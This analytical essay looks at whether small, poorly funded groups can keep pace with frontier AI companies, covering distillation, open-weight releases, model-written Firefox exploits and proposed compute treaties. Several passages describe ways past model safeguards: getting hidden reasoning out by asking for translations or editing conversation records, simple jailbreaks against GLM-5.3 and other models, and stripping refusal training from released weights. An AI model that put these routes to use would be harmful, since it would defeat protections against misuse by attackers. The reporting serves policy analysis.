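The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, many of which came from the human contestants' published work. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The agents also needed supervision. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and one Claude session sat idle for about 22 hours after the agent stopped to ask for instructions. Prime Intellect calls the result a lower bound, and the models have improved since. But in this trial, the agents produced the kind of small gain that speedruns already produce, and didn't find anything like a new paradigm.

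Agents may also be learning to choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

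For a small group, this could be worth more than cheaper chips. Experiments take most of an AI company's research compute, and lack of expertise was one of the main obstacles to copying GPT-3. At 2.3-fold efficiency, $10,000 spent on experiments would achieve as much as $23,000 spent by a leading expert. If efficiency kept doubling at the same rate for another year, it would grow another sixteenfold, and a small group could afford experiments that are now out of its reach. Greater efficiency would help Byrnes's scenario most, since finding a new method may depend more on choosing the right small experiments than on running large ones.

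However, large companies have the same models and can run far more copies of them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A hobbyist spending at that rate would run out of money in just over four days. A volunteer group's $1 million would cover one researcher's AI use for about 14 months, with nothing left for experiments. OpenAI also gets its models at cost and can use them before release.

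The agents still do some tasks much better than others. OpenAI estimated that in October they completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. As long as people have to do or check much of the work, a small group will struggle to use many agents at once. As the agents become more reliable and need less supervision, the number a group can pay for will matter more.

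### What happens after a discovery

A small group that finds a better method has to keep it secret to stay ahead of larger rivals, but most inventors publish. Magakyan and colleagues note that Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek trained Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 with Muon. These companies benefited from Muon without paying for its invention. PyTorch, the free software that many AI developers use, now includes Muon, with separate settings for Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

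Epoch AI makes the same point about competition between companies. Developers with little compute can copy those with a lot, but big companies can also copy small developers, and they follow the academic literature closely. A method that everyone adopts doesn't reduce a large company's advantage, and one that works better at scale increases it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that such methods make it harder to slow algorithmic progress without also limiting compute.

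Byrnes's account suggests that a new paradigm would spread this way too. He expects it to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and openly publish their papers and code, so the big companies could read about the method before it did anything impressive. Byrnes also lists scale and speed among the ways a brain-like system could surpass people, so a company that trained one on 100,000 chips would probably get a more capable system than a group with ten chips.

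The discoverers might still keep the crucial step secret, or the companies might ignore it because it looked unpromising. Byrnes thinks a method could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in anywhere from zero to two years, and at the short end even a brief head start would be enough. This is the only way a small group could reach the frontier without first catching up. Past evidence doesn't rule it out, but the cheap inventions so far have cut costs by much less than Byrnes's scenario requires, and the large companies quickly adopted the best of them.

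## What if companies stop releasing their models?

Unless a small group makes a discovery like the one Byrnes describes, it can get near the frontier only by downloading companies' weights, training on their models' answers or renting their services. A company can stop offering any of these with its next model, and several have changed their minds about openness in the past two years.

### Who gives models away, and why

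Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 Chinese ones that were better than any Western rival until October 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark Open and the American startup Reflection announced Beam. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks the models that handled the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Eight of the top ten were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those. The ranking overstates open models' share of all AI use, because most Claude users, for example, don't go through OpenRouter.

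These companies have several reasons to give away models that cost them millions of dollars. A free model can attract users who wouldn't pay for a second-best one. Outside developers then find its faults and build tools for it, two of the benefits that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, listed in a 2024 essay favouring openness. The companies also sell access to their own models, and Lambert reports that some now require large resellers to negotiate a share of the revenue in their licences. Nvidia gains indirectly. As *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) explains, more open models mean more people running AI on Nvidia's chips, and the company has put about $800 million into Reflection.

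Nvidia's reason to release models looks the most durable, since Nvidia earns money whichever model people run. A model developer may have less reason to release its models as it catches up with the leaders, because a company with one of the best models can charge for it. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open-weight.

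Meta has changed course quickly on open releases. In July 2024, when Zuckerberg published the essay, its Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model. Meta later discussed dropping the open release of a larger Llama model, and reports said that its next generation would be closed. By April 2026 it was promising to open versions "eventually", as Epoch AI recounts. It released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer in August and the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the larger model runs on two Mac Studio computers and had extra safety training because of its open release.

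Meta's return to open models is only partial. A few days earlier it had announced Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it is keeping closed. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a safety-tuned copy of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with version 1.3. Muse Spark Open's licence requires a separate agreement from any company with revenue above $20 million a month. It also covers the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

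Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, but the company has kept publishing weights, most recently for Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. Other Chinese companies became more open after DeepSeek released R1. Baidu had been committed to closed models, then published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. If one company's success can persuade its rivals to publish weights, a decision by DeepSeek or Moonshot to stop could also spread.

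Small developers now have more American alternatives to Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling in 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Small developers could fall back on these if Chinese companies stopped releasing their models, but Ergo is about three months behind the best Chinese model.

### The argument over distillation

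In 2026 the US government considered restricting open-weight models, in a dispute that grew out of distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February of distilling its models, and OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on theirs. In April a White House memorandum warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

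Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the debate over restricting open models. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic asked the government to restrict open models made through unauthorised distillation. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that officials were considering measures short of a ban, including security warnings and limits on government purchasing. In an earlier review, officials had also considered using the Entity List, which would have stopped Americans from using a listed company's technology without a licence.

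On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter against premature restrictions. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, and Microsoft counted more than 270 organisations by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI's signature conflicts less with its reported request than it seems to, because the letter also supports targeted action against unlawful copying.

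People who want limits mostly argue from safety. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic objects that distillers release models close to the frontier without comparable safeguards, which could help people cause serious harm with biology or hacking. Some independent evidence supports the worry about safeguards. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. A company can fix a closed model after someone finds a way around its safeguards, but it can't recall published weights.

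According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They argue, however, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face, for instance, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its own. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks the defensive benefit is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Closed models can be misused too, since another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that bypassed the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

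Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation theft. Copyright doesn't cover text that a model wrote without enough human authorship, and a company can hardly claim that answers it sells to anyone with an account are trade secrets. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Sokhansanj wants the government to prosecute the use of false accounts to get round a ban, which may break US computer-crime law, and to study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities.

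Later evidence weakens two of Sokhansanj's supporting points. Sokhansanj wrote that DeepSeek had built strong models with few exchanges with Claude, but Anthropic has since counted far more. Sokhansanj also wrote that nobody had shown that distillers were extracting hidden reasoning, which might count as a trade secret, but Anthropic reported in October that they had been. The case for studying the effect still holds, because neither finding shows how much the copied text improved a model.

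IDC asks why companies that already control access to their models need the government's help. Anthropic answers that anyone copying a model can move to a less protected provider. But ending distillation completely would not settle the safety dispute, because GLM-5.2's help with risky tasks would matter just as much if Z.ai had trained the model entirely on its own data.

### No ban

In August, the White House showed companies a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of new models before release. The framework covers the top closed American models and exempts open-weight ones, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Exempt models might still face review if their abilities jump, according to people familiar with the plan cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

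Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was working on narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models by ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The ban would also cover "derivative models", such as those made by fine-tuning or distilling a banned one.

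Neither proposal would stop a hobbyist from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a startup hoping to sell software to the government would have to avoid Chinese models, which might reduce the demand that keeps companies publishing weights.

### Harder to copy

The closed companies can also limit what others learn from their models. The simplest way is to withhold the strongest ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Epoch AI notes that if leading companies reserved their best models for themselves or chosen customers, companies with less compute would struggle to keep up through distillation. A small developer couldn't use the best model or learn from its answers.

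A company can also sell a model's answers while hiding its reasoning. Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Students that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4%, while those that saw only summaries scored 71.8%, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The second group failed 44% more tasks but still scored high, so summaries seem to slow copiers without stopping them. However, we would need the students' scores before training to know how much either kind of text taught them.

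Distillers had found ways to extract the hidden text, for example by asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic now blocks such requests. Editing the record of a conversation had allowed repeated attempts, so customers who opened accounts after 31 August 2026 can't do it with Anthropic's newest models. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and charges for many of the requests it blocks. It estimates that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99% but also turn away paying customers who would have bought trillions of tokens.

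These checks matter less for a small actor than they seem to. One ordinary account is enough for a project the size of s1, and the small student model that Allouah and colleagues tested did about as well with a modest open-weight teacher.

The larger effect would come through the companies whose weights the small actor downloads. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) attributes much of these companies' ability to keep pace to constant distillation from the best closed models, though he expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes over. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges with Claude fell by 90–99%, it would still have 230,000 to 2.3 million, around the million examples that Lambert says a company might use to start a model off in a new area. Anthropic's defences would have to spread to other providers before they made much difference. Moonshot released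 K3.1 Pro eight weeks after the limits on new accounts began, which is too soon to show any effect.

### A cut-off, step by step

If every company stopped publishing weights after December 2026, the weights already downloaded would still be available. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB, so anyone with an ordinary hard drive could keep a copy, and people would go on sharing them.

The lag would then grow by one month every month. K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier in early December, so it would be 15 months behind after a year and more than three years behind after three. The practical difference could grow faster than the lag. On CAISI's scale, the frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace it would gain another 690 points in a year, which would multiply its odds of solving a given task by about 53. A model that started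 the year level with the leader and did not improve would then solve about one in 54 of the tasks that the leader solved half the time.

Small groups could fall behind a little more slowly by fine-tuning the models already released, building better tools around them and running them on cheaper hardware as it appeared. But they would have no newer open-weight model to use as a teacher, and large-scale reinforcement learning costs more than they can pay. They could still rent newer models as long as companies sold access to everyone. If companies also reserved their best models for chosen customers, small groups would lose their newest teachers as well.

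Beyond the models already released, a small actor would have only what it could build. Kimi K2.5's training run cost about $12 million. By the lag formula, the volunteer group could afford to repeat it in 2.7 years if costs fell 2.5-fold a year, or in 1.1 years if they fell tenfold a year. A hobbyist would need 7.7 years or 3.1 years, respectively. Until then, the already released K2.5 would be better than anything they could train from scratch, and K3.1 Pro would stay better for even longer.

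The wait would probably be longer, because those rates apply when everyone can read about new methods. Companies developed most of the methods that Barnett traced. If they stopped publishing their research as well as their weights, costs would fall more slowly for everyone else.

A complete cut-off is unlikely to happen by accident, because every company, across several countries, would have to stop releasing its models, for different reasons. The most likely common cause is probably a change of policy in Beijing, since the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping currently supports open weights while stressing human control of AI. If only the Chinese companies stopped, small actors would fall back to the best American open-weight model, which would put them about three months further behind at first.

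### Early signs

A long gap between a company's releases is weak evidence that it has stopped releasing its models. In mid-October Lambert asked where Moonshot and Z.ai had been since July and August, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a week later. Six months without a new best open-weight model from any country would be more worrying, though open-weight models once took 14 months to match GPT-4 while companies were still releasing them.

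The delay between selling a model and publishing its weights would be a better early sign. Moonshot took 11 days with K3.1 Pro. A delay of several months, or a promised release that never came, would suggest that the company was reconsidering whether to publish weights. A growing gap between a company's best model and the one it gives away, as at Meta, would suggest the same. Developers could also hold back more abilities, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro's exploit writing.

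The clearest signs from Washington would be an Entity List decision, a ban on derivative models that applied beyond government buyers, or an extension of the testing framework to open weights. The clearest signs from closed companies would be more models available only to selected customers, and account limits like Anthropic's at every major provider.

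## Does being behind make small actors harmless?

A lag describes a model's rank relative to the leaders, not its level of ability. If the best closed model gains a dangerous ability in April and small actors are a year behind, they will have the same ability the following April, however much the leaders have improved by then.

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then to spread as costs fall. It may be hard to predict when such an ability will appear, because practical abilities can emerge abruptly even though a model's accuracy at predicting text improves smoothly.

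Being behind matters more where people compete directly, as in trading or law, because most of the reward may go to whoever has the best model. A year-old trading program may earn nothing against newer ones, but a model of the same age that can break into computers through a particular security flaw can still do so until somebody fixes the flaw.

### An open-weight model against Firefox

When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. An attacker can study the correction to find the flaw, then attack people who don't have the update yet. In the past, few attackers could do this because it took a lot of time and skill.

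In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, could write attacks from public security fixes by itself. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that it produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer.

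Each attack in the Firefox study cost about $1,000 in compute. The model had up to 48 hours, and its quickest attempt took 12. The whole study cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. A volunteer group could afford to repeat it but a hobbyist could not, though a hobbyist who already had a working set-up could pay for ten attacks. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, although the researchers had described it to the model as a security exercise.

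Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute. Ament and colleagues don't think this shows that Chrome would withstand attacks that used better prompts or a stronger open-weight model. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. Attacks of this kind should therefore be harder now.

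Anthropic's closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already done something similar. It built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on 8 June. An open-weight model was doing comparable work within five months. The two tests were not identical, but the delay is close to the six to seven months that Barry measured on hacking benchmarks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

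The researchers did not have to build or even modify a model. Being many years behind at training models from scratch offers no protection once a company has published a model that can do the harm.

### Preparation time for defenders

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models, which it put at four to seven months in mid-2026, as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones.

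Anthropic tried to use the window by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after announcing the programme, Anthropic concluded that similarly capable models had reached attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but AISI also says that people who have a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

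Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start. In mid-August, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights later that month. It had also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

The usual reply is that defenders will always have the stronger models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have had the advantage until now because they need only one weakness, while defenders have more code than they can check. A model that can check everything would remove much of that advantage. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

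Defenders' weak point is speed. Axios notes that most cyberattacks already use known flaws that companies haven't patched, because their staff have to test each update and arrange downtime. Attackers can also use each published fix to locate the flaw. A defender who finds a flaw five months before attackers do gains nothing if customers take six months to install the fix. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

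Defenders might fail even with superior models in fields that greatly favour attackers. Pilz and colleagues give biotechnology as a possible example.

### Why a model may not be enough

In biology, though, a dangerous project also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that skill a model could supply. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other half had only the ordinary internet.

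Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models did help with parts of the work. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% versus 55%), although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models frequently suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

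Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect on novices but weak evidence against a moderate one. People with some training might also benefit more from a model than novices do.

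Small actors can now run models of about that standard. By April 2026, a Qwen model that fits on one gaming graphics card matched GPT-5 at medium effort, and GPT-5 came out as the trial was ending. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much a model on a home computer might help a beginner today, but not to how much the largest downloadable models might help. It is a poor guide to hacking, where the model can do the whole job on a computer and no manual skill is needed.

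### Which small actors would the rules cover?

Small actors can do some kinds of harm, but limits on large companies may still be worthwhile, depending partly on which of a small actor's activities a rule covers.

Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. For example, a law requiring safety tests for models above 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 and Grok 4 but not DeepSeek-R1. It would cover no small actor, because $1 million buys about a twentieth of that compute. But if the most dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models, as Pilz and colleagues expect, overseeing a few large companies would still address the worst risks for a time.

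The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets far lower limits:

- It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer used only permitted methods.
- It would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, because so many capable models are already public that the authorities could not stop people from using them, only from improving them substantially.
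- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, or with more memory, would have to be in a monitored facility.

The limits fit together. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a person with an unmonitored cluster could cross the lower line but would struggle to cross the upper one. This table compares the treaty with the imaginary law:

| What the small actor does | Law above 10²⁵ FLOP | Draft treaty |
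|---|---|---|
| Runs an existing model | Not covered | Allowed |
| Fine-tunes one, as DeepSeek did for R1's smaller students (under 10²¹) | Not covered | Allowed without approval |
| Trains from scratch for $10,000 (5 × 10²¹) | Not covered | Allowed without approval |
| Trains from scratch for $1 million (5 × 10²³) | Not covered | Needs approval |
| Pools computers, as for Covenant-72B (5 × 10²³) | Not covered | Needs approval, but harder to detect |
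| Looks for a much cheaper method | Not covered | Restricted |

Hobbyists could do nearly everything they do now. The main exception is hardware for the largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, and Kimi K3's files take up 1,560 GB, so anyone wanting to hold the whole model on GPUs would have to use a monitored facility.

Pooled training is harder to deal with. The treaty's definition of a cluster includes chips in different places that are networked to work together, but inspectors would still have to find them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies, but notes that competent opponents might evade the traffic checks.

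A dangerous model that already exists would be a much bigger problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it, and nobody can prove that every copy of its files has been deleted. Barnett concludes that governments would find it far easier to prevent the training of such a model than to control it afterwards. The treaty is designed for a world where existing models are tolerable, so a company that published a catastrophically dangerous one would undermine it more than any small, unfunded developer could.

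Better methods would also make the limits less effective. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then in two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 do today, and in just over four years a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²². Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency that could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. But if the limit kept falling, it would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict not only compute but also research on general AI. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and the treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check what they were doing.

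### Applying the lag formula to a halt

Frontier spending normally grows so fast that small actors fall further behind each year. A halt would stop the target moving, and the lag formula shows how long they would then take to reach it. For a result that first cost $1 billion:

| Yearly fall in cost | Hobbyist, $10,000 | Volunteer group, $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (only chips improve) | 44 years | 26 years |
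| 2.5-fold | 12.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 10-fold | 5 years | 3 years |

For the hobbyist at 10-fold, the calculation gives ln(1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln 10 = 5 years. The garage-developer argument is right that small actors would eventually get there, but "soon" would mean at least three years for the best-funded of them at the fastest rate in the table, and longer if they spent part of their money on experiments.

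These waits apply to building a model from scratch. A small actor could also start from the best model available for download, which was about three months behind the closed frontier in December 2026. If every company stopped training at once, the remaining gap might be small enough for a small actor to narrow with further training. The treaty's limit on post-training addresses this route. A volunteer group could afford about five times the compute the limit permits, but a hobbyist could afford only a twentieth of the limit.

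### Would costs keep falling?

The rates in the table come from years when large companies were spending more and more, so they might not last through a halt. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets, rather than time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, because the two methods behind most of the gains saved more compute in larger runs. If the largest runs stopped growing, much of that progress would stop too, and companies would no longer have a reason to pay for the research.

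Other evidence suggests that progress would continue under a cap. In his earlier study of 36 training methods, Barnett found that researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half. That may understate what capped researchers could do, because they would learn to use their chips more carefully. They might also turn to methods that suit small budgets, which are what a garage developer needs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports small-scale tests in which methods that help at any size together cut the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold. If costs normally fell 2.5-fold a year, that saving would equal about 16 months of progress.

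AI agents are the biggest uncertainty. They would still be available during a halt that allowed the use of existing models, and they are getting better at choosing experiments. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress without a large training run, and that rules aimed at human researchers would then be much less effective. A discovery like the one Byrnes expects would make the table irrelevant.

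Chip prices could rise or fall. Companies that stopped training might have spare chips to rent out, and halving the rental price would shorten the wait by about nine months at the 2.5-fold rate. But the treaty would let governments cap chip production, and manufacturers might invest less in better chips if they expected fewer sales.

If a halt also restricted research, a rate between 1.3-fold and 2.5-fold seems most likely, and at those rates a hobbyist would wait 13 to 44 years. If research continued freely with help from agents, I would not rule out a tenfold rate.

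### What the time is worth

The case against a halt is that it only postpones the problem. Costs would keep falling at some rate, so the limits would have to get tighter and more intrusive, and one unexpected discovery could end the arrangement early. Barnett admits that nobody knows how much spread of hardware or methods would be too much, so governments might notice only afterwards that they had lost control. A halt would also have drawbacks from the first day. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and investors, the end of the American lead, and monitoring powers that governments could abuse.

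Scher and colleagues want a halt to give people time to find out how to make very capable AI safe, and to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, and their treaty could last for decades. Project Glasswing is a small example of what a delay can achieve. Defenders found thousands of flaws in five months, but that doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed the fixes.

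How useful the delay is depends on whether governments and researchers would use it well, which the lag formula can't predict. Under the formula, anyone who can spend $1 billion could break a halt first, because they have no wait. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the treaty and secret state projects in member countries as threats to its survival, and either could have that much money years before a volunteer group could do the same work for $1 million.
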